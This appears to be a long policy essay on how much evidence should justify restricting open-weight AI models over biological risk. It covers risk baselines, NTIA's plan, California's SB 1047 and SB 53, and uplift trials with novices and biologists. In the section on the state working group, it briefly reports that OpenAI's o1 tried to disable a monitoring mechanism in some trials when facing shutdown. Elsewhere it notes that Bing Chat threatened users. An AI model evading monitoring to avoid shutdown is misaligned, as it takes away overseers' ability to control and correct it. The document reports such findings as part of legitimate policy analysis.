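Experiments make this worse because they detect large differences much more easily than small ones. If 6% of novices succeed before the first release and each release raises the rate by a tenth, the first release takes it to 6.6%. A study would need about 26,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. It would need only about 160 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the whole rise over ten releases, from 6% to 15.6%. Ten affordable studies that each compare a model with its predecessor will therefore probably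 return mostly null results, even though one affordable study using the original baseline would probably find the increase.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, compares this to the frog that does not notice the water heating up. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

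Defenders of the moving baseline can reasonably reply that a fixed baseline attributes to a model what others have already made possible. In the example, the tenth developer would be blamed for a 159% increase in risk, most of which was there before. Blocking only the tenth model lowers the risk from 2.59 times the original level to 2.36 times, a cut of 9%, and achieves nothing if a similar model appears elsewhere. The public also loses all the model's benefits. NTIA valued marginal risk for this reason, as a guard against treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Tse and colleagues likewise consider the added risk minimal if a model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible.

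The defenders are right about decisions on a single model. A regulator should ask what difference blocking that model would make, since earlier releases can't be recalled. But their reply does not justify a rule that lets all ten models through. Someone writing the rule before the first release can still affect the final level of risk, so they have to consider all the releases together. It makes sense to use the moving baseline for decisions about individual models and a fixed one for an overall ceiling on risk. The ceiling will still seem unfair to the developer who reaches it, who may have added no more risk than the others.

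Tse and colleagues use a mixture of this kind. They prescribe the heaviest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. On its own, this rule would let a model that needs the heaviest testing today pass with the lightest in a few years, though it would be just as dangerous. They therefore add fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress should change the release threshold.

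The total risk might not rise if defences improve fast enough. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions this possibility. In the example, defences would have to cut the risk by about a tenth after every release. Ten rounds of a 10% rise followed by a 10% cut would leave the risk about 10% below where it started.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA acknowledged the main weakness of waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". By then, restricting an open model is of little use. NTIA added that this problem could persist unless research and monitoring improved, which was the aim of its three-step plan.

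The plan relies on closed models usually being ahead. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability first, the government has some time before open models catch up, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". The government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of the leading closed models, or compelling them where it had the authority. It would also fund research and set criteria for which models needed testing before anyone published their weights. For each risk, it would choose indicators and thresholds in advance. It would then evaluate the evidence by measuring the runway and comparing the indicators with the thresholds. Finally, it would restrict models or take other action, such as controlling dangerous materials. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access to models, and thought the marginal risks should substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

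An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much expertise a person still needs when a model helps, and how hard the materials are to get. If an average adult could make a weapon, even with heavily regulated materials, officials would restrict models. If it takes a specialised master's degree and the materials are free of legal restrictions, they could restrict either the models or the materials. If it takes a specialised doctorate and the materials are even lightly regulated, they would do nothing. NTIA offered these suggested responses only as an illustration, but all of them depend on what people could do with the model's help, and none requires an attack or even an attempt. The report therefore supports a demand for measured uplift or something close to it, and it is a misreading to cite it in favour of waiting for victims.

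The plan gives no warning if an open model is the first to acquire a dangerous ability. It also works badly for anyone who insists on seeing misuse before restricting models, because a closed model's safeguards may prevent the incidents that would serve as the warning. And it needs enough lead time for the government to test a model, make a decision and enforce it. NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of these risks, and that building this capacity was a large part of the recommendation.

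### After January 2025

Less than six months after the report was published, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. NTIA's plan was only a recommendation.

Some of the monitoring went ahead anyway, with a different purpose. The Trump administration had CAISI compare models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and the Commerce Secretary called the result an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. These reports do measure the runway. Recent estimates range from about four to eight months, which is enough time to test a model but very little to pass a law. CAISI put DeepSeek V4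 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in spring 2026. It found GLM-5.2, released that June, similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking.

The tests do not always come before release either. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights, though the model was already available. It placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. Tests like these measure what a model can do and how readily it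 refuses, but they do not compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they do not measure marginal risk in the way Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

The step from evidence to action is the least developed part. In June 2026, the government took two closed models, both Claude models, offline with an order. But it planned to exempt open models from the voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models that the White House drew up that summer, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers open-weight models made by US companies, and adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence, if any, would bring those models back under review.

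## California's vetoed bill and the dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In the summer of 2024, while NTIA was reporting that there was too little evidence to restrict open weights, California's legislature was finishing a bill that would have restricted some models without waiting for harm. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted a much weaker law, SB 53.

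### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill mainly covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes a model committed with little human oversight counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other comparably grave harms also counted.

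The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, prepare a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

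SB 1047 was less precautionary than a licensing scheme, because no official had to approve a release. The developer judged whether its own model was safe to release, and the Attorney General could sue if that judgement looked wrong. The largest fines applied only when a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

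The bill also accommodated the argument that dangerous information is already online by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But it would have required developers to test for what others might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. Anyone planning to publish weights would therefore have had to assess how an attacker might use the model without its refusals.

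### The opponents and the veto

Representative Zoe Lofgren and several other California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. They allowed that the risks might justify precaution but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. They described the 2024 evidence fairly, but the bill's findings were about what "future development" of AI might make possible, which evidence about existing models could not settle.

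In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that its criteria, cost and computing power, would burden harmless uses of large models while leaving out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he wanted any Californian approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean data on how their capabilities are developing.

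Newsom was therefore not demanding realised harm, or even observed misuse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues present him as objecting that the bill addressed risks nobody had observed. They quote his words about science but leave out his sentence about catastrophe, which makes his standard of evidence look stricter than it was. Still, he never said how much evidence would have been enough, and his own warning about small models was a prediction. Wiener replied in a press release from the California Senate that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

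### What the state's experts accepted as evidence

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that Newsom commissioned. Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. She and four other contributors, including the lead writer Rishi Bommasani, had also signed the 2024 article in favour of a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, so one might have expected them to insist on observed harm.

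Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence-based policymaking "is not limited to data and observations of realized harms". They also accepted evidence from modelling and simulation, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and comparisons with historical cases. They reasoned that medicine can insist on randomised trials, but the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that. As an example, they wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

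The bomb example is of limited help because people can predict what a bomb will do from the physics, whereas the working group had just explained that the science of evaluating AI is undeveloped. A better argument for accepting tests as evidence is that they had begun to produce worrying results. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In another experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of trials when the scenario implied that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that such experiments probably did not show any immediate risk. The biological results are evidence of capability, but they do not measure how much the models help novices in practice, and they fall far short of demonstrating harm.

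The group drew three main lessons from history:

- **The internet.** Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s, but the network's designers had built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial network, its flaws were very hard to remove.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette makers knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, and paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled.
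- **Fossil fuels.** Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately while telling the public that the projections were speculative.

The internet example is the most relevant to open weights because it concerns choices that are hard to undo. But it does not show what a sensible rule would have been in 1975, or whether that rule would have limited the network's benefits. The group also described regulation that had worked well, such as building codes and seat belt rules, to show that safety rules need not spoil a technology.

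Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk. Because the evidence on the gravest risks was inconclusive, they proposed gathering more through published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and incident reports. In effect, they used a broad definition of evidence to justify collecting more of it, but they did not say how much would justify holding back a model.

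### What SB 53 enacted

SB 53 follows this advice in part. The law's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries about models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

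| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
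| Theft of a model's weights | Report within 72 hours if it increases the risk of critical harm | Report within 15 days if it leads to death or injury |
| Highest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The only restraint on release is indirect. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a company that promised to withhold dangerous models could be fined for breaking the promise. But a developer could also write a framework that promises very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

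Late amendments also weakened the law as a source of evidence. Legislators removed independent audits, although the working group's main lesson from the oil companies was that outsiders should check what companies claim. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer need not report it. The law's wording seems to allow the same silence if the police foil an attack that a model helped to plan. Such near misses are the evidence that someone waiting for observed misuse would most want, so it makes little sense to make demonstrated harm a condition for reporting them.

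### A minimum level of confidence

The commentator in AI Frontiers would probably tolerate SB 53 but not SB 1047. The commentator argues that risk depends on the probability and size of the harm and on "the confidence of those estimates", so a frightening but poorly supported estimate should count for less. The commentator wants governments to restrict open models only when the danger is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Other parties can take many of these measures: banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that synthesise DNA can control what they sell.

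The commentator also thinks that precaution burdens open models more than closed ones. Closed developers can comply with rules about misuse fairly easily, but someone who has published weights may face open-ended liability for what strangers do with them. Laws that exempt cheap models impose these rules on open developers all at once as their models near the frontier. If those developers respond by keeping their models behind the frontier, businesses and public agencies will have to rent the best AI from a few companies, which the commentator calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025, developers had shared 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests that many people use the freedom to adapt open models.

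These drawbacks are real, but treating confidence as a separate multiplier is a mistake. If a governor equally trusts two experts who put the chance of disaster at 1% and 9%, the governor's estimate should be 5%, which already reflects their disagreement. Lowering it further because the experts disagree would count the same doubt twice. A better reason to discount a speculative estimate is that it may come from people who study a danger because it worries them, or may be far out of line with experience of similar technologies. But estimates can also be too low, and a confidence threshold protects only against overestimates.

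Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased towards understating risks. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others, so researchers can train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements while subtler prejudice remains. And a system can work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful flights. Requiring a high standard of evidence will therefore lead policymakers to repeatedly neglect risks that companies can hide, that are hard to measure, or that have no precedent.

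Financial interests can also distort the evidence, in either direction. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen authors who asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, Li among them, had commercial ties that their article did not disclose. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. On the other side, the AI Frontiers commentator points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models, which would burden them less than open developers. Closed developers may also gain from public fear of open models.

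### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper and colleagues set a passage from Lofgren's letter beside two older statements and invite readers to guess which is about AI, to show how familiar the demand for evidence is. One statement comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The other comes from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. The three sound alike, but people who are right to ask for evidence sound much the same as people who are stalling. The danger turned out to be real in the cases of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To learn how often such demands are mistaken, one would also have to count the false alarms.

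A more basic difference between tobacco and catastrophic AI risk is that smoking was already killing people in large numbers, and researchers had measured it. By 1954, a study for the American Cancer Society had found that smokers died at a rate 52% higher than non-smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, the year before the doctor testified. By then the evidence met even the realised-harm version of the demand, so an honest regulator applying it would have acted. There is no comparable evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The tobacco case therefore does not show that demonstrated harm is too high a standard.

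The tobacco comparison does show that people can keep raising a standard of evidence if nobody fixes it in advance. Cigarette makers never said what evidence would persuade them, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Anyone who asks for demonstrated harm from AI can avoid the comparison by saying beforehand which result would be enough. NTIA's illustrative thresholds were a start, but Newsom did not say what evidence would satisfy him.

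Fossil fuels are a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect most of it. In a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, scientists estimated that carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25% by 2000, and warned of melting ice and rising seas. This supports the working group's view that modelling can justify action. However, climate scientists could compare their models with temperature records every year. AI researchers can track capabilities in a similar way, but they have much less evidence for estimating how much harm a given capability will cause. The climate case supports acting on a well-tested model, which does not yet exist for catastrophic misuse of AI.

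In both cases, companies knew things the public did not, and this is the parallel that applies best to AI. AI developers hold the results of their internal tests and, for closed models, the records of what users ask. The working group was careful not to attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI developers, and several developers have published alarming findings about their own products. But developers choose what to publish, and a rule that allows release until someone finds evidence of danger gives them a reason not to look for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the defects they notice, because the documents may later help someone sue them.

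### Can a duty to produce evidence settle the matter?

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a model, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring tests and records. They concede that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 goals include a national AI institute, registration of advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, reports on security and use after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine in February 2025 and the United States one. SB 53 contains some version of about half of the 15.

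The two camps are close on this point. The AI Frontiers commentator would accept outside evaluations and, if necessary, a duty to document each decision to release a model. Casper and colleagues do not insist on banning anything yet. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Anthropic supported the bill, and the trade groups that wanted changes complained that it left out small developers, whose models, they said, could also be capable of catastrophic harm.

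The agreement ends once the evidence is available. In the earlier example, a model doubled novices' success rate in a study too small to be conclusive. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of that result, but the developer could then release the model. The law leaves that decision with the developer, as the demonstrated-harm standard does. It also allows developers to publish the summary on the day of release. With a closed model, outsiders still have time to object and the company has time to respond, but with an open-weight model, the public learns of the danger when it is too late to withdraw the weights. A duty to produce evidence would be more useful for open-weight models if developers had to publish the results some weeks before release.

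Even asking for evidence involves a judgement about which risks are plausible. SB 53 applies to catastrophes that no AI model has caused, so legislators had to rely on foresight to pass it. Someone who insists on realised harm before any regulation should oppose it too. Some opponents of process rules also fear that the reports required now will later be used to justify bans. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people, which is what evidence is supposed to do. That is a good answer for anyone who sincerely wants better evidence, but it will not reassure a developer who expects officials to read every ambiguous result as a warning.

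The reports should cost the largest companies fairly little. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary, worried that hackers might steal them from the state, and said that the facts of an incident may still be unclear after 15 days. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error. Reviewing the reports also costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

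SB 53 is cheap to comply with partly because it does not require any particular test. The study in the earlier example would have needed about 700 participants instead of 100 to have a good chance of detecting a doubling, and a developer might have to repeat it for each major model. A law that required evidence of this quality would cost developers far more than one that requires summaries of whatever they chose to do. Open-weight developers would probably find the cost hardest to bear, because they earn nothing directly from people who download a model and run it themselves.

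## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

The 2024 planning studies involved no laboratory work, and the few hands-on studies that followed had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to learn skills like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

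Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication.

### A laboratory without instructions

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. After a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, 76 participants were randomly assigned to the internet-only control group and 77 to the group with models. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The group with models could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block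 dangerous questions and answers.

The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final one in measuring RNA. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no instructions. Participants were given a goal and had to work out which procedure to follow and which items to request from a stock list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help, even on an online forum. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

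### Nine successes

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Only nine people completed all three, four with models and five without. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
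| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main result is null, with a wide interval. If 6.6% is the true success rate without models, the rate with them could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled novices' chances of completing the core tasks, but they could still have doubled those chances or cut them by three-quarters.

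Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and the forecasters they consulted expected 12% and 27%. Both predictions overestimated the absolute gain, since the trial's interval for the difference between the groups ends at about 7 percentage points. But both implied that models would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial's results do not rule that out. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rule that required statistically significant uplift would not have restricted any of these models, and probably would not have done so even if they had doubled the odds.

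The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with models succeeded more often, about six days sooner, and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one low p-value is weaker evidence than it would be otherwise.

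After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. The interval makes an average gain of more than 2.6-fold unlikely, but it still allows for no gain or a modest loss. Its upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. Active Site's summary gives a different range, 0.69 to 2.4, which is the model's estimate for completing the three core tasks.

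Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

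### What held people back

Sceptics of biological risk can reasonably cite these results. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, yet beginners who could consult it all summer were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners without AI models. Their job was also easier than an attacker's, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less confident in them, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

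The detailed results only partly support the argument about manual skill. Growing cells takes careful technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. But more than half of the internet-only group learned it, and it was the task on which models seemed to help most. Assembling DNA involves more desk work, such as analysing sequences and choosing the right pieces, and the models often gave wrong answers about it. People who used them sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. A better model could avoid these errors of knowledge without its users gaining any manual skill.

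Some participants also made little use of the models' capabilities. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although asking about a picture of unhealthy cells is an obvious use. Those who used the models most did not do better at growing cells. This may mean that more chatbot use would not have helped, or that people asked more questions when they were struggling.

### Larger gains at a desk

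In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported on novices who used roughly the same generation of models for work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each.

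The trial's main reported result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. Nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

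The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. A person can improve a written test score by copying a good answer, but a beginner in a laboratory has to recognise a bad answer, carry out a good one, and notice when something has gone wrong. Large gains on written tasks can therefore accompany small gains in the laboratory, so a regulator who uses a written test to measure practical uplift will probably overestimate it.

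One exercise suggests that AI models raised written scores partly by acting as better search engines. In a virology design problem, everyone received the scientific paper that described the method, and people without AI scored 58% against 53% for people with it. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the advantage of AI, because participants no longer had to find it. But this was the least reliable of the tests, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

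### Trained biologists

Undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience are not the people most likely to make a biological weapon. A trained person who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain more from a model, and the evidence on that comes mainly from one developer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

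In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described a more demanding test. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. As mentioned earlier, the twelve who used the model without its safeguards scored 0.64, and the six who had only the internet scored 0.37.

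The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with the model averaged 4.3 of them, and the best had two, so nobody produced a protocol that would have worked. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out. The test therefore shows that AI made trained people better at planning, but it does not address the sceptics' point about laboratory work. The groups were also small, and an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged fewer critical failures (5.6) than a group using the newer Claude Opus 4.6 (6.6).

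More than a dozen specialists also questioned Mythos Preview about weapons. Their median rating was that it would save an expert meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating, which was for insights that few experts could provide. Several found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that they might be missing its mistakes there, a problem that novices have with every answer.

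Whether novices or specialists pose the greater danger depends on how many there are and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose one person in 1,500 has a doctorate in biology, and people with and without one are equally likely to want to kill. Specialists are then the greater danger only if each is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. On the trial's core tasks, 6.6% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, so a specialist could be at most about 15 times as likely to succeed. But an attacker has to do much more than those tasks, and a novice's chance of completing all of it may be so close to zero that specialists account for nearly all the danger.

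People who can judge a model's advice will probably benefit from a better model before people who can't. If a government waits until studies show that a model helps beginners, the model may already have been helping trained people for some time. This argument is plausible, but apparently nobody has published a controlled laboratory trial of whether AI helps trained biologists with this kind of work. They may also have less to gain, since some could do the work unaided.

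Trials with experts are harder to run. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the novice trial, explains why in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly, so two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, much as the ten non-scientists alternated in the computer study.

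### Eight months is a long time

The trial started on 26 June 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview followed that spring. On a virology test where experts average 22%, Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%.

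Anthropic has become more worried in its assessments since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a critique by outside researchers, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with only basic technical training with known weapons. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more tests with human participants.

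The trial arguably provides little evidence about newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. But the case that newer models are more dangerous rests mostly on written tests and expert opinion. People had similar evidence about the models of mid-2025 and on that basis expected a much bigger effect than the trial found. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than another high test score. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat, although Active Site has said it will repeat the work and Anthropic has said it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

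Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they would still use quick tests for each release, and the trials would show how well those tests predict results in a laboratory. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such a study, rather than money. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading sets of written biology questions, and most of that was fixed, so adding another model would have been cheap.

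He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model helps attackers more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. This does not work for open-weight models, and because they catch up with closed models in four to eight months, there is little time to test a closed model first. A trial that began on the day a closed model came out, and took as long to report as this one, would finish around the time people could download an equivalent model, or later. Researchers could give a government early results, since the laboratory work took only eight weeks, but officials would still have little time to act on them.

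Because of the same delay, the trial is less out of date for open-weight models than for closed ones. By February 2026 the best open models were probably about as capable as the closed models in the trial. The trial ran its models without classifiers, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. The trial is therefore some evidence that these open models don't give novices a large uplift. It does not cover open models that someone has trained further on biology, and no laboratory trial seems to have tested one.

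Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, and to think in advance about which results would require using them. Good filters take months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless scientific questions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and the trial later included that model. The null result does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. If Anthropic had waited for the result before deciding, Opus 4 would have been available without those safeguards for about nine months, and the company would have released several newer models by then.

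## A forecasting study of what evidence would change minds

Before the results of the novice trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to say how different results would change their view of the danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These answers help to show whether anything short of a catastrophe could satisfy people who demand evidence.

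The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, whether the pathogen escaped by accident or somebody released it on purpose. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts.

### Predictions and revisions

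| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

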